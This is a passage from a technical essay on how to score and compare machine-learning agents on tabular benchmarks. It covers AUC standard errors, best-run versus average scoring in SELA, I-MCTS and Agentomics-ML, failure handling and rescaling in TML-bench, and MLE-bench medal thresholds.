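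For a holdout of 300 rows, half of them positive, and an AUC of 0.74, Q₁ is 0.587, Q₂ is 0.629 and A² is 0.548. The variance is 0.00081, which gives a standard error of about 0.029 and a 95 percent interval from 0.68 to 0.80. The standard error is nearly three times the run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0107, and about as large as the agents' full gain over the starting script on the 2006 holdout. Reducing it to 0.0107 would take about 2,100 balanced rows.

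Unbalanced classes increase the standard error further, because the rarer class limits the precision. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a clinical study of acute lung failure, applied the formula to 193 patients, 41 of whom were expected to be positive. At an AUC of 0.75, the standard error was 0.047, compared with about 0.035 if the same number of patients had been split evenly between the classes.

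Scoring both models on the same rows removes part of this error, as it did with accuracy, but detecting small gaps still takes many rows. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many patients are needed to compare two tests on the same people, again at 80 percent power. Distinguishing an AUC of 0.82 from one of 0.80 takes 909 positive and 909 negative cases if the two tests' continuous results have a correlation of 0.8, and 2,807 of each if the correlation is 0.3. With 150 of each and the higher correlation, the smallest detectable gap is around 0.05, whereas the widest gap in the flight study was 0.0095.

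Those figures are for two finished models. An evaluator comparing pairings also has the runs to deal with, and the small holdout makes them look more erratic than they are. Suppose that the holdout errors of any two delivered models have a correlation of 0.8. The part of the error that they do not share has a standard deviation of about 0.013, which adds to the true run-to-run spread:

√(0.0107² + 0.013²) ≈ 0.017.

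Detecting a gap of 0.0053 then takes about 160 runs of each pairing instead of 66, and detecting a gap of 0.0095 takes about 50 instead of 20. Even with that many runs, the answer would apply only to these 300 rows.

Choosing a model is affected less. If another 300 balanced rows serve as a validation set, with the same correlation of 0.8, the validation score has a correlation of about 0.64 with a model's true quality. Using that score to pick the best of three attempts would gain about 0.006 on average over a single attempt, compared with 0.009 for a perfect choice. This assumes that the agents have not already overfit those rows by tuning on them.

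The calculations above use 0.0107, which comes from agents that trained on 100,000 rows and compared their candidates on another 100,000. An agent with a few hundred rows chooses its features and settings by scores that may be off by several hundredths, so its results could easily vary more between runs. Before using 16 s²/d² on a small table, an evaluator would have to measure s on that table, and even ten runs give only a rough value. The 95 percent interval for a standard deviation estimated from ten normal draws extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Because the formula squares s, it could recommend anywhere from about a third to twice the right number of runs.

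## SELA and Agentomics-ML: best-run scores against averages

Few published comparisons use close to 50 runs per pairing. Three to five is more common, and some papers report both the average and the best run. In the SELA (2024) and Agentomics-ML (2025) comparisons, the winner on some datasets depends on which of the two scores is used. Much stronger language models have since replaced the ones they tested, so neither comparison is a guide to choosing an agent today, but both report enough numbers to work out how each scoring rule affected the results.

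### One run of AutoGluon against three of everything else

SELA is an agent that builds a predictive model by tree search. A language model first writes a pool of ideas for each stage, such as cleaning the data, building features and training the model. In each trial, called a rollout, the search picks one combination of ideas, and another agent, Data Interpreter, writes and runs the code for it. The validation score then determines which branch of the tree the search explores next.

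Chi, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared SELA with four other methods on 20 tables. Two, AIDE and Data Interpreter on its own, are agents. The other two, AutoGluon and auto-sklearn, are conventional automated machine-learning programs, which train models from a fixed set of algorithms and combine the good ones, without a language model. The tables have between 506 and 143,330 rows. The team split each one 6:2:2 into training, validation and test rows, so the six tables with fewer than 1,500 rows had fewer than 300 test rows each. SELA made 10 rollouts per run. Every method except AutoGluon had three runs on each dataset; AutoGluon had one.

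That makes 13 runs per dataset, which the team pooled and ranked from 1 to 13. A method's average rank is the mean of its runs' ranks, and its best rank is the rank of its top run. On diamonds, a table of nearly 54,000 gemstone prices, the two methods came out like this:

| Method | Ranks of its runs | Average rank | Best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELA | 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AutoGluon | 2 | 2 | 2 |

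AutoGluon's only run beat two of SELA's three, and AutoGluon leads by average score, but SELA leads by best score. Across the whole benchmark, SELA also leads by best rank, beating AutoGluon on 13 datasets and losing on 7, which is the 65 percent win rate the paper presents, while AutoGluon leads 11 to 9 by average rank.

If the two methods were equally good on every dataset and their scores varied at random, each of the four runs would be equally likely to come top. Three of the four runs are SELA's, so SELA would have the best run 75 percent of the time, which predicts 15 wins. It actually had 13, or 65 percent, and a win rate below the predicted one is no evidence that SELA is better. It isn't evidence that SELA is worse either, since equally good methods would produce 13 wins or fewer about one time in five.

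AutoGluon's average and best scores are the same in every row because it had only one run. Liang, Wei and colleagues (2026), who follow the same protocol in *I-MCTS*, run AutoGluon once because they regard it as deterministic, meaning that the same data and settings always produce the same model. If it is, more runs would not have changed its scores. The tilt toward the agent remains and can even be larger. If AutoGluon's fixed score is the median of an agent's possible scores, the agent's best of three beats it unless all three runs fall below the median. That has a one in eight chance of happening, so the agent wins 87.5 percent of the time.

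The best-run column has a reasonable defence. If AutoGluon returns the same model every time and SELA doesn't, a user with time for three attempts can gain from rerunning SELA but not from rerunning AutoGluon. The user benefits only if they can tell which of the three models is best without looking at the test labels. They could also spend the extra time on AutoGluon, for instance by letting it train for longer. In this comparison, AutoGluon ran once, on its default settings.

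Unequal numbers of runs can't explain all the reversals. AIDE, SELA and Data Interpreter each had three runs, yet AIDE and SELA swap places on boston, a table of 506 house prices, and SELA and Data Interpreter swap on credit-g, which has 1,000 loan applicants. These reversals depend on how widely each agent's scores vary between runs. On credit-g, Data Interpreter's score averages 48.1, and its best run reaches 53.2. (The score is F1, which combines how many of the predicted positives are right with how many of the real positives the model finds, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) AIDE's scores vary far more on the same table. Its best run scores 48.4 but its average is 21.6, so the other two runs must have averaged about 8. AIDE is therefore only 4.8 points behind Data Interpreter when their best runs are compared, but 26.5 points behind on average.

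Over all 20 datasets, the order of Data Interpreter and AIDE also depends on which score is used. Data Interpreter is slightly ahead by average, 47.4 to 47.1, but AIDE is ahead by best run, 51.8 to 50.2.

### The protocol in a later paper

I-MCTS is a variant of SELA that writes new ideas during the search, after examining the code and results of earlier attempts. Liang and colleagues tested it on the same 20 datasets, again with three runs for the agents and one for AutoGluon, and reprinted the older scores of AutoGluon, auto-sklearn, AIDE and Data Interpreter. Thirteen of the datasets are classification tasks. Counting from the paper's detailed results, I-MCTS compares with AutoGluon on these as follows:

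| Score used for I-MCTS | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Best of three runs | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Four datasets turn from losses into wins. On one of them, segment, I-MCTS averages 91.1 against AutoGluon's 93.5, and its best run scores 93.7.

On the seven regression datasets, the reprinted scores and the new ones are also probably on different scales. The paper converts root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical size of a miss, into a score of 1/(1 + log(1 + RMSE)), so that higher is better. On diamonds, AutoGluon scores 13.8 and I-MCTS 26.8. With natural logarithms, those scores correspond to errors of about $515 and $14, and an error as small as $14 is hard to believe. With base-10 logarithms, 26.8 corresponds to an error of about $540, which is plausible. The other six datasets show the same pattern.

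The paper reports an average of 58.6 for I-MCTS, though its per-dataset scores average 58.0. Converting the regression scores to natural logarithms lowers the 58.0 to about 53.2, and AutoGluon's average is also 53.2. The same conversion lowers I-MCTS's best-run average to about 55.2. If the diagnosis is right, I-MCTS leads AutoGluon in overall score only when the best of its three runs is counted.

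Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the same bias with ordinary algorithms on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows. He refitted models with different random seeds and reported the best seed's AUC. Logistic regression gained nothing, because its result doesn't depend on the seed. Random forests gained 0.012 from the best of five seeds. That gain disappeared once datasets reached 5,000 rows, which suggests that it was almost entirely due to luck on the rows used for scoring.

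Roth separates the part of a selection gain that comes from noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, from the part that comes from real differences among the candidates, which doesn't. When he picked the best of several algorithms or settings by test score, some of the gain remained at 100,000 rows. An agent's runs differ in more than the seed and are more like different algorithms, so part of a best-run score can reflect a better model. The size of that part is very hard to estimate on a holdout of 200 rows.

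### Five runs each, and most of them failures

Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2025) tested Agentomics-ML, an agent for biologists, on six datasets of DNA and RNA sequences. Each case is a string of letters that the agent has to decide how to turn into numbers, unlike a row in an ordinary feature table, but the scoring raises the same questions. Agentomics-ML works through fixed steps, and a program checks the output of each step before the agent can continue. At the end of a run, the agent keeps the version with the best validation score. It never sees the test set.

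Every method ran five times on each dataset. AIDE and Agentomics-ML both used GPT-4.1, while Data Interpreter ran with several models. In the "zero-shot" baselines, a language model wrote the whole program in one reply and could not run it or fix its errors.

Most of the competitors' runs produced nothing usable. AIDE delivered a working model in 3 of its 30 runs, Agentomics-ML in 28 of 30. Two of AIDE's three successes came on a dataset of human promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene (in this case, promoters without a common marker called the TATA box). It is also where Agentomics-ML had its only two failures. The measure is accuracy:

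| Scoring rule | Agentomics-ML (3 successes) | AIDE (2 successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 0.925 | 0.920 |
| Mean of successful runs | 0.899 | 0.905 |
| Mean of all five, failures scored at 0.5 | 0.739 | 0.662 |

The paper prints the first two rows. The last row treats a failed run as if it had delivered a model that guesses between two equally common classes:

(3 × 0.899 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.739 and (2 × 0.905 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.662.

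Agentomics-ML wins, loses and wins again, on the same ten runs.

None of these three rankings is reliable by itself. The individual scores can be reconstructed from the published means, maxima and standard deviations: AIDE's two successful runs scored 0.920 and 0.890, and Agentomics-ML's three scored 0.925 and roughly 0.89 and 0.88. The gap of 0.006 between the means is about a third of its standard error. By the 16 s²/d² formula, detecting that gap would take more than 200 successful runs of each agent. The larger gap in the last row arises almost entirely because Agentomics-ML succeeded three times and AIDE twice. If those counts were swapped and the averages among successful runs stayed the same, AIDE would lead by 0.743 to 0.660.

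Martinek and colleagues used the promoters dataset as a prototype while developing their agent. They disclose this, and say they made no changes to the prompts or settings after testing on the other five datasets. Still, the prototyping makes a narrow win on promoters less convincing than one elsewhere.

The overall ranking also depends on how runs are summarized. By best run, Agentomics-ML beats every other automated method on all six datasets, and the paper calls it the "unanimous leader". By the mean of successful runs, it leads on four. On one of the enhancer datasets, its five runs average 0.827, while a zero-shot program from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only one of five attempts that worked, scores 0.864. Scoring the four failed attempts at chance level (0.5) lowers Claude's average to 0.573. When all failures are scored at chance level, Agentomics-ML again leads on all six datasets.

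A best-run table also doesn't show how uncertain a difference is. The paper includes a version of its agent without feedback between iterations. The version with feedback has the higher best score and the higher mean on all six datasets, but the difference is significant in a t-test on only two.

### Whether a failure should count as a guess

Scoring failures at chance level is established practice in conventional automated machine learning. *AMLB* (2022), the benchmark from which SELA took most of its datasets, replaces a missing result with the score of a constant predictor. For every row, this predictor returns the overall class proportions in classification and the average target value in regression. The reason given is that failures are more common on some kinds of data, such as large or unbalanced tables, which may also be harder. Leaving out crashes would therefore raise the average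 of a program that crashes on hard tasks. Filling the gap with the program's average on other parts of the data has the same drawback.

*AMLB* describes the penalty as severe, since the constant predictor is often much worse than any model the programs deliver. Another objection, for agents, is that a user sees at once that a run has crashed and can start another, whereas a bad model may go unnoticed for months. Someone who reruns an agent until it succeeds can expect the mean score of the successful runs, but the failed runs use up time and money. At the success rates on the promoter dataset, getting a successful run takes about 1.7 attempts on average with Agentomics-ML and 2.5 with AIDE. At AIDE's rate over all six datasets it would take ten, and on four of them AIDE never succeeded.

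The exact score assigned to failed runs may not matter much. On the promoter data, Agentomics-ML comes out ahead for any failure score below 0.887, so the order would be the same with a score of 0.55, which a constant predictor could get by always choosing a slightly larger class. The evaluator still has to set the failure score before seeing the results, and the right value depends on the measure. For average precision, which the paper uses on one of its six datasets, chance level is about the share of positive cases.

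Publishing the success rate, the mean of the successful runs and the individual scores would let readers apply whatever penalty they prefer and make errors easier to catch. One zero-shot baseline, DeepSeek-R1 on the enhancer dataset mentioned above, has a mean of 0.765 and a best score of 0.568, which is impossible. It had two successful runs with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the better one must have scored about 0.768, and the printed figure probably has one wrong digit. Correcting it would move the baseline from last among the methods that worked on that dataset to above both versions of Data Interpreter that worked there. Another baseline, o4-mini on a dataset of open chromatin regions, has the same problem, with a mean of 0.609 and a best score of 0.506. Neither error changes which method wins overall.

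### The best of three against the human record

A successor system used a newer language model and had no failures in 60 runs. Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentomics*, ran it three times for eight hours on each of 20 biomedical datasets, half of which have fewer than 1,500 rows. They report that it set a new state of the art on 11 of the 20, comparing its best run with the best published result by human experts. To their credit they also print the mean and the worst run, so anyone can redo the count:

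| Score used for Agentomics | Datasets where it beats the human record |
|---|---|
| Best of three | 11 |
| Mean of three | 5, and one tie |
| Worst of three | 2 |

Of the 60 individual runs, 19 beat the human record. On one protein dataset, about how well variants of the coronavirus spike bind to human cells, the three runs had rank correlations of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.93 with the measured values. Only the last beat the human record of 0.75.

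The human record is the best score researchers have published on that test set, so it would be odd to compare it with the agent's average. If the claim is that the system has produced a better model than any published one, the best run is the relevant evidence, though narrow margins on small test sets leave room for doubt. On a dataset of 523 potentially heart-toxic compounds, for example, the AUC is 0.892 against 0.891. But a biologist deciding whether to spend about $9 on one run should look at the mean and the worst run.

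It is also unclear whether a biologist who ran Agentomics three times could pick out the best run. Agentomics makes its own validation set in each run when the user doesn't supply one, so validation scores from different runs may be computed on different rows. Martinek and colleagues found that validation scores within a run usually tracked test scores closely. The median correlation was 0.59 among the weakest 15 percent of runs and 0.97 among the rest. A bad run is therefore more likely than a good one to have a misleading validation score, which makes it harder to discard.

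### Matching the score to the decision

Much of the disagreement between these columns disappears once the reader knows what decision the score is meant to inform.

| What the reader wants to know | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| What can I expect from one attempt? | Average over all runs, with failures counted by a stated rule |
| How good is the model when a run succeeds? | Average over successful runs, printed beside the success rate |
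| What will I get if I make k attempts and keep one? | Holdout score of the run chosen on validation data |
| Can this agent ever find a really good solution? | Best run, with the total number of runs |

As in the flight study, the best of k runs is a legitimate score if the evaluator chooses the run without using the holdout. Comparing agents also requires the same k for every method.

Choosing a run by its holdout score rather than its validation score can change a result more than the agent's design does. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured this on a set of Kaggle competitions, many of which use non-tabular data. In one condition, the agent made independent attempts of up to six hours each until it had used 24 hours. The attempt with the best validation score beat 64.2 percent of the human entries on average. Improperly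 choosing the attempt with the best hidden test score raised this by 6.8 points, to 71.0 percent. They also compared four ways of organising the search, always choosing on validation. The largest gap between any two was 2.7 points, and its 95 percent interval included zero.

The inflation also differs between methods, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. When one agent worked in a single long session, choosing on the test scores added only 1.9 points. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest this is because the agent used the same validation procedure throughout, which made its own scores easier to compare. On a smaller set of tasks, they compared an agent that could delegate work to helpers with three parallel agents that could message each other. The three agents were ahead, 68.6 to 67.4, when selection used test scores, but the agent with helpers was ahead, 63.6 to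 58.9, when selection used validation scores.

Giving every method the same k is harder when one of them is deterministic, because three identical AutoGluon runs add no information. A fairer comparison would give AutoGluon the time and computing power of all three agent runs, or would run it three times with different seeds or settings and choose among the results on validation data. If the experiments are already finished and one method has fewer runs than the rest, the evaluator can compare every method at that smaller k, using the expected best score. AutoGluon had k = 1 in the SELA comparison, and the expected best of one run is the average, so the like-for-like result of the two published counts is the 11 to 9 in AutoGluon's favour.

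Some researchers want only the best run, so an average doesn't suit their purpose. *Automating ML for Science* treats its benchmark as a search for discoveries, where the main result is whether the best run contains a new idea about the scientific problem. On one problem, ATAT, four runs of the same agent differed from the baseline by +0.8, +0.5, +0.9 and −0.3 percent. A scientist can take the +0.9 run, read its code and test the idea on new data. The other three runs have no bearing on whether the idea is sound, but they help in estimating how often the agent will find it.

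## TML-bench: failed runs, time budgets and rescaled scores

In the SELA and Agentomics-ML comparisons, the winner on a table could depend on whether the average or the best run counted. A benchmark that gives each model one overall score involves several more such choices, because it has to combine results across runs, time limits and tables with different measures. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) describes each step in combining them, so readers can work out how each one affects the ranking.

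### Ten models, four tables and three time limits

TML-bench compares ten open-weight models from 2025 inside one agent program, Kilo Code, which normally runs as an extension to a code editor. Newer models have overtaken all ten, so the ranking matters less today than the method behind it. The tables come from four Kaggle competitions. In each, a fifth of the rows form the holdout:

| Task | Training rows | Holdout rows | Measure |
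|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers who leave ("churn") | 12,000 | 3,000 | AUC |
| Retail foot traffic in Würzburg | 41,155 | 10,289 | RMSE |
| Road accident risk | 414,203 | 103,551 | RMSE |
| Exam scores | 504,000 | 126,000 | RMSE |

Two of the four tables have more than 400,000 training rows, so half of the overall score has little to do with small data.

Each model worked on each table with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, for 12 settings per model. The clock covers everything from reading the task to writing the submission file. A run that exceeds the limit by more than a small grace period counts as a failure, even if it has already written a submission file. The speed of the service that hosts the model therefore affects the result. Under the 240-second limit, writing 6,000 tokens (pieces of words) takes one of the agent's four minutes at 100 tokens a second and two at 50.

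### Five successes, however many attempts

For each setting, Pinchuk takes the earliest five successful runs and reports their median holdout score. This is a good rule because it prevents an evaluator from making twenty runs and picking a favorable five. But failed runs and the number of attempts have no effect on the median.

Here are two invented models on the churn table:

| Model | Attempts, in order | Median of first five successes |
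|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.926, 0.924, 0.928, 0.925, 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Erratic | fail, 0.927, fail, fail, 0.924, 0.926, fail, 0.925, fail, 0.928 | 0.926 |

A model that succeeds with probability p needs 5/p attempts on average to collect five successes, so one that fails half the time needs about ten. At 1,200 seconds per attempt, that can take 200 minutes, compared with 100 for a model that never fails. The two models tie if their successful runs score the same, even though a single run of the less reliable one has a 50% chance of failing.

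An evaluator could instead take the median of the first five attempts and rank every failure below every success. The steady model would still score 0.926, but the erratic model's median would be a failure. Unlike scoring failures at chance level, this rule needs no numerical penalty if at least three of the five attempts succeed.

The same problem has affected a published comparison. Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, gave AIDE a shared record of bugs, so that different branches of its search would not keep rediscovering the same ones. They ran both versions ten times on each of nine tabular tasks. The improved version succeeded in all 90 runs and the original in 73. Yet the results table, which averages only successful runs, names the original as the winner on two tasks:

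| Task | Original AIDE | With shared bug record | Original, failures scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5E8 | 0.969 (6 of 10 succeeded) | 0.967 (10 of 10) | 0.581 |
| S5E12 | 0.727 (7 of 10 succeeded) | 0.725 (10 of 10) | 0.509 |

The last column is the successful average multiplied by the success rate. This calculation also seems to explain why instructions to tune models more thoroughly raised AIDE's score by up to 0.388 on S5E8 and 0.218 on S5E12. Those gains equal the differences between 0.581 and 0.969 and between 0.509 and 0.727. If the table reporting the gains also scores failures as zero, nearly all of the improvement on these two tasks came from avoiding failed runs rather than building better models.

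Scoring a failed run as zero is also misleading when lower scores are better. On a task about liver cirrhosis, nine successful runs of the original AIDE averaged an error of 0.394. Counting one failure as zero lowers the average to 0.355, so the failure makes the agent look more accurate. Compared with that lowered average, the tuning instructions appear to make AIDE worse by 0.024 to 0.035. But if all the tuned runs succeeded, their average errors were about 0.379 to 0.390, slightly better than the original's successful runs.

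Au and colleagues warn that averaging over successful runs hides failures. There is still a reasonable case for it, because some failures are the hosting service's fault. Pinchuk mentions intermittent service errors among the causes of failure streaks. TML-bench also avoids the bias from crashes on hard tasks that *AMLB* identified, because every model in its tables has five successes on every task. Within a task, though, the successful runs may differ from the failed ones. Under a strict time limit, some of the failed runs were probably training larger models. Pinchuk charts success rates separately, but the leaderboard score doesn't include them.

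### What a median of five leaves out

The median also discards information about the runs that did succeed. For some of the least stable settings, Pinchuk prints the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores. With five scores and the usual definition of quartiles, its two ends are the second-best and fourth-best runs:

| Model | Task and limit | Second best | Median | Fourth best |
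|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Foot traffic, 600 s | 0.0669 | 0.0686 | 0.1661 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | Foot traffic, 1,200 s | 0.0702 | 0.1075 | 0.2217 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Exam scores, 240 s | 9.04 | 9.05 | 10.60 |
| TNG-R1T2-Chimera | Exam scores, 600 s | 9.09 | 10.20 | 13.44 |

These scores are errors, so lower is better. Two of DeepSeek's five successful runs had errors of at least 0.166, but its median of 0.0686 is close to the best model's 0.0658. Chimera had three poor runs, and its median is much worse than its second-best score.

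A single run can therefore change a median of five abruptly. Suppose 40 percent of a model's successful runs go badly wrong. The median will look good if no more than two of the five runs are bad, which happens 68 percent of the time. Otherwise it will look bad, so the same model could rank near the top or near the bottom. A mean would reflect every bad run, though one very large error could dominate it.

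### The models that are not in the table

The results include only models with five successful runs in each of the 12 settings. This keeps the comparison complete, but readers can't tell whether a model missing from the ten listed failed or was never tested.

Whether an unreliable model qualifies depends largely on how many attempts the evaluator allows. With ten attempts per setting, a model that succeeds half the time has a 62 percent chance of reaching five successes in one setting, but only a 0.3 percent chance of doing so in all twelve. With twenty attempts per setting, the chance for all twelve is 93 percent. A benchmark with this rule should publish the maximum number of attempts and list the models that fell short. Excluding models also affects the scores of those that remain, because the next step measures each model against the weakest one in the table.

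### Stretching and squeezing the scores

An AUC of 0.92 and an RMSE of 8.7 can't be averaged directly. Within each task and time limit, Pinchuk therefore reverses the sign of error measures, so that higher is better, and converts each median x to

score = (x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the worst and best medians among the ten models. The best model gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others keep their relative distances. The conversion loses the size of the differences in the original units, and with it any sense of whether they matter.

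On the accident-risk table at 1,200 seconds, the best median RMSE is 0.05619 and many models are within a few ten-thousandths of it. If the worst were 0.05650, a model at 0.05629 would get a rescaled score of 0.68, compared with 1 for the best, although its RMSE is only 0.0001 (0.2 percent) higher. Even with 103,551 holdout rows, the standard error of one model's RMSE is about 0.00012 if its errors are roughly normal (RMSE/√(2n)). Much of that error cancels when models are compared, because they predict the same rows, but the rescaled score does not measure what remains.

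The opposite happens on the churn table. At 1,200 seconds, GPT OSS 120B has the best median AUC, 0.9280, while Nemotron 3 Nano has 0.8131. The scores below assume that Nemotron is the weakest, and the three AUCs in the middle are invented.

| Median AUC | Score with Nemotron included | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9280 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9260 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.9240 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.9200 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
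| 0.8131 | 0.00 | |

The gap between the first and fourth models grows from 0.07 in one column to 1 in the other, although nothing about the top four models has changed.

Within one setting, rescaling never changes the order. It can do so once the scores are averaged across tasks, because the weakest model on a table determines how much that table counts among the others. Take two invented models, X and Y, on just these two tables:

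| Model | Churn AUC | Accident RMSE | Average with Nemotron | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9280 | 0.05629 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Y | 0.9200 | 0.05619 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Removing Nemotron from the benchmark moves the lead from Y to X. This assumes that Nemotron is neither best nor worst on accident risk, so that removing it doesn't change the scores there.

Using ranks instead of rescaled scores would stop a weak model from narrowing the gaps between the others, but the order would still depend on which models were included. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on a history test by accuracy, speed and length of output, then averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude, Claude lost a place on speed and fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.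 They found similar reversals in 44 of 57 subjects. The order could change in the same way if ranks were averaged over four competitions.

Scoring against a fixed reference point avoids this problem, because adding or removing an agent leaves the other agents' scores unchanged. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave agents seven machine-learning tasks, one of them tabular, and measured each agent's average as a percentage improvement over a supplied starting script. Medal thresholds from the original competitions, which MLE-bench uses, can also serve as a common scale.

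A fixed reference still gives the tasks unequal weights. The top agent in Kampa and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, improved on the starting scripts by 30 percent on average. Nearly half of that improvement came from image classification, where accuracy doubled from 0.34 to 0.69. On the tabular task it rose from 0.81 to 0.97, a gain of 20 percent. If the benchmark had measured the reduction in errors instead, the tabular task would have counted for more, because its errors fell by 85 percent, compared with 53 percent for images.

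### The best of three time limits

After rescaling, each model has three scores per competition, one for each time limit. Pinchuk's main leaderboard takes the model's highest score in each competition and averages those scores over the four competitions. This average doesn't show how much time the model needed or whether extra time helped it.

It also treats a lead at 240 seconds as equal to a lead at 1,200 seconds. On the churn table, MiniMax-M2.1 has the best median at the shortest limit, 0.926671, and GPT OSS has the best at the longest, 0.928000. Both score 1.0 for the competition, although GPT OSS's median is higher. Up to three models can share the top score this way, or more if there are ties.

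Like any best-of-k score, the highest of three scores also favors models whose results vary more between runs. If scores are normally distributed, the median of five runs has a standard error of 0.54 run-to-run standard deviations. For a model that gains nothing from extra time, the best of three such medians will on average be 0.45 standard deviations too high. A user couldn't reproduce this choice because it relies on holdout scores, and users usually know how much time is available anyway.

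The final average gives the four competitions equal weight and hides how a model's results vary between them. A model that comes first in two competitions and last in the other two scores 0.5, the same as one halfway between best and worst in all four. Pinchuk charts the ranks by competition, which shows some of this variation.

MiniMax leads the main leaderboard. An appendix gives five alternative leaderboards: one averages all 12 settings, one uses only the 1,200-second results, and three are rank-based versions of these two rules and the main one. The choice of rule can reverse the order of two models. Suppose one model scores 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 at the three time limits in every competition, and another scores 0.8 throughout. The first wins 1.0 to 0.8 under the main rule and on the 1,200-second leaderboard, but loses 0.57 to 0.8 when all 12 settings are averaged.

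The printed medians show how much the main rule helps MiniMax. At 1,200 seconds, MiniMax leads on foot traffic and exam scores, while GPT OSS leads on churn and GLM-4.6 on accident risk. Under the main rule, MiniMax also gets a full 1.0 on churn because of its 240-second result. For someone with twenty minutes, the 1,200-second leaderboard is the relevant one, and it also avoids choosing among time limits once the results are known.

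### More time or different instructions

Average performance rose with the time limit, but each limit also had its own instructions. Those for 1,200 seconds steered agents towards XGBoost, the boosted-trees library from the flight study. Pinchuk acknowledges that the effects of time and instructions can't be separated. Repeating the 1,200-second runs with the 600-second instructions would have allowed a direct comparison, and would have required 200 successful runs beyond the 600 in the main results.

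Pinchuk checked whether the median for each model and competition ever got worse as the time limit increased, and in 23 of the 40 cases it never did. If neither time nor instructions made any difference, noise alone would put the three medians in that order about one time in six, or in roughly 7 of the 40 cases. So the changes in time and instructions did help overall. The 17 exceptions don't show that extra time harmed those models, because noise can easily reverse the order of two medians of five runs. Under the normal approximation, a true gain of about 0.6 run-to-run standard deviations at each step would produce about 23 cases in which the median never got worse.

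MiniMax's error on foot traffic fell from 0.066846 to 0.065770 and then to 0.065489, a reduction of only 2 percent for five times as much time. A chart of rescaled scores can't show this improvement, because MiniMax was the best model at every limit and so scores 1.0 all three times. A model that was the weakest at every limit would likewise stay at 0, even if it halved its error. To study the effect of time, a reader needs the original units or a scale that stays the same at every limit.

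Agents can also stop before the time limit. In Kampa and colleagues' benchmark, most agents used nearly all the time available, but Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 used about half of it on average and still had the best mean score on three of the seven tasks. A table of scores by time limit should therefore include the time each agent used.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

Kaggle competitors often publish their code and discuss what worked, so a model trained on that material may reproduce a known solution instead of finding one. Pinchuk turned off internet access during runs, kept the holdout labels outside the agent's workspace, and chose only models whose pretraining data ended before the competitions began. The latest knowledge cutoff listed is June 25, 2025, and the earliest competition opened in late October 2025. High scores are therefore much less likely to come from memorised solutions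 than they are with older competitions.

Pretraining cutoffs don't rule out contamination entirely, because developers continue training a model after pretraining. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for Nemotron 3 Nano gives the same pretraining cutoff of June 25, 2025, but the data used in later training has a cutoff of November 28, 2025, about a month after the earliest competition opened. There is no sign that the later data included competition material, and Nemotron's score of 0.8131 on the churn table gives little reason to think it had seen the answers. A contamination check should still use the later of the two dates. Cutoff dates also can't rule out contamination when a competition reuses an older public dataset.

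With this control, a fixed set of tasks will go out of date, because newer models will have later cutoffs and fair tests of them will need new competitions. Cost should be less of an obstacle, since Pinchuk puts the marginal cost of running the full suite at around $10. An evaluator could therefore afford twenty runs per setting instead of five, which would halve the standard error from run-to-run variation.

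## MLE-bench: medal rates and borrowed baselines

TML-bench's rescaled scores depend on which other models take part. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, instead compares agents with a fixed group, the people who entered the original Kaggle competitions. An agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have placed high enough on the human leaderboard. The main result is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that earn a medal of any colour. This rate doesn't show how far each score was from the threshold.

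### From a Kaggle competition to a medal

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, removed those that Kaggle vets less strictly, screened the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. They rated 22 as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could write a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding training time. They rated another 38 as medium and 15 as high. Small tables are rare in the benchmark. Its repository labels four of the 22 low-complexity tasks as tabular, and only one of them, nomad2018, has fewer than 100,000 rows.

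In nomad2018, Kaggle competitors predicted properties of transparent materials that conduct electricity. They had 2,400 labelled rows for training, and their predictions were scored on rows from a separate test set of 600. MLE-bench gives the agent 2,160 of the labelled rows and holds out the other 240 for scoring. The medal thresholds still come from human scores on Kaggle's test rows, so the agent is more likely to win a medal if its holdout rows happen to be easier. The MLE-bench team checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. That check would reveal a badly skewed split but not a small difference in difficulty.

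The thresholds follow Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entrants |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 entrants |

A medal is supposed to mean about the same thing in every competition, but bronze requires finishing in the top 40 percent in a field of 50 teams and in the top 10 percent in a field of 1,000.

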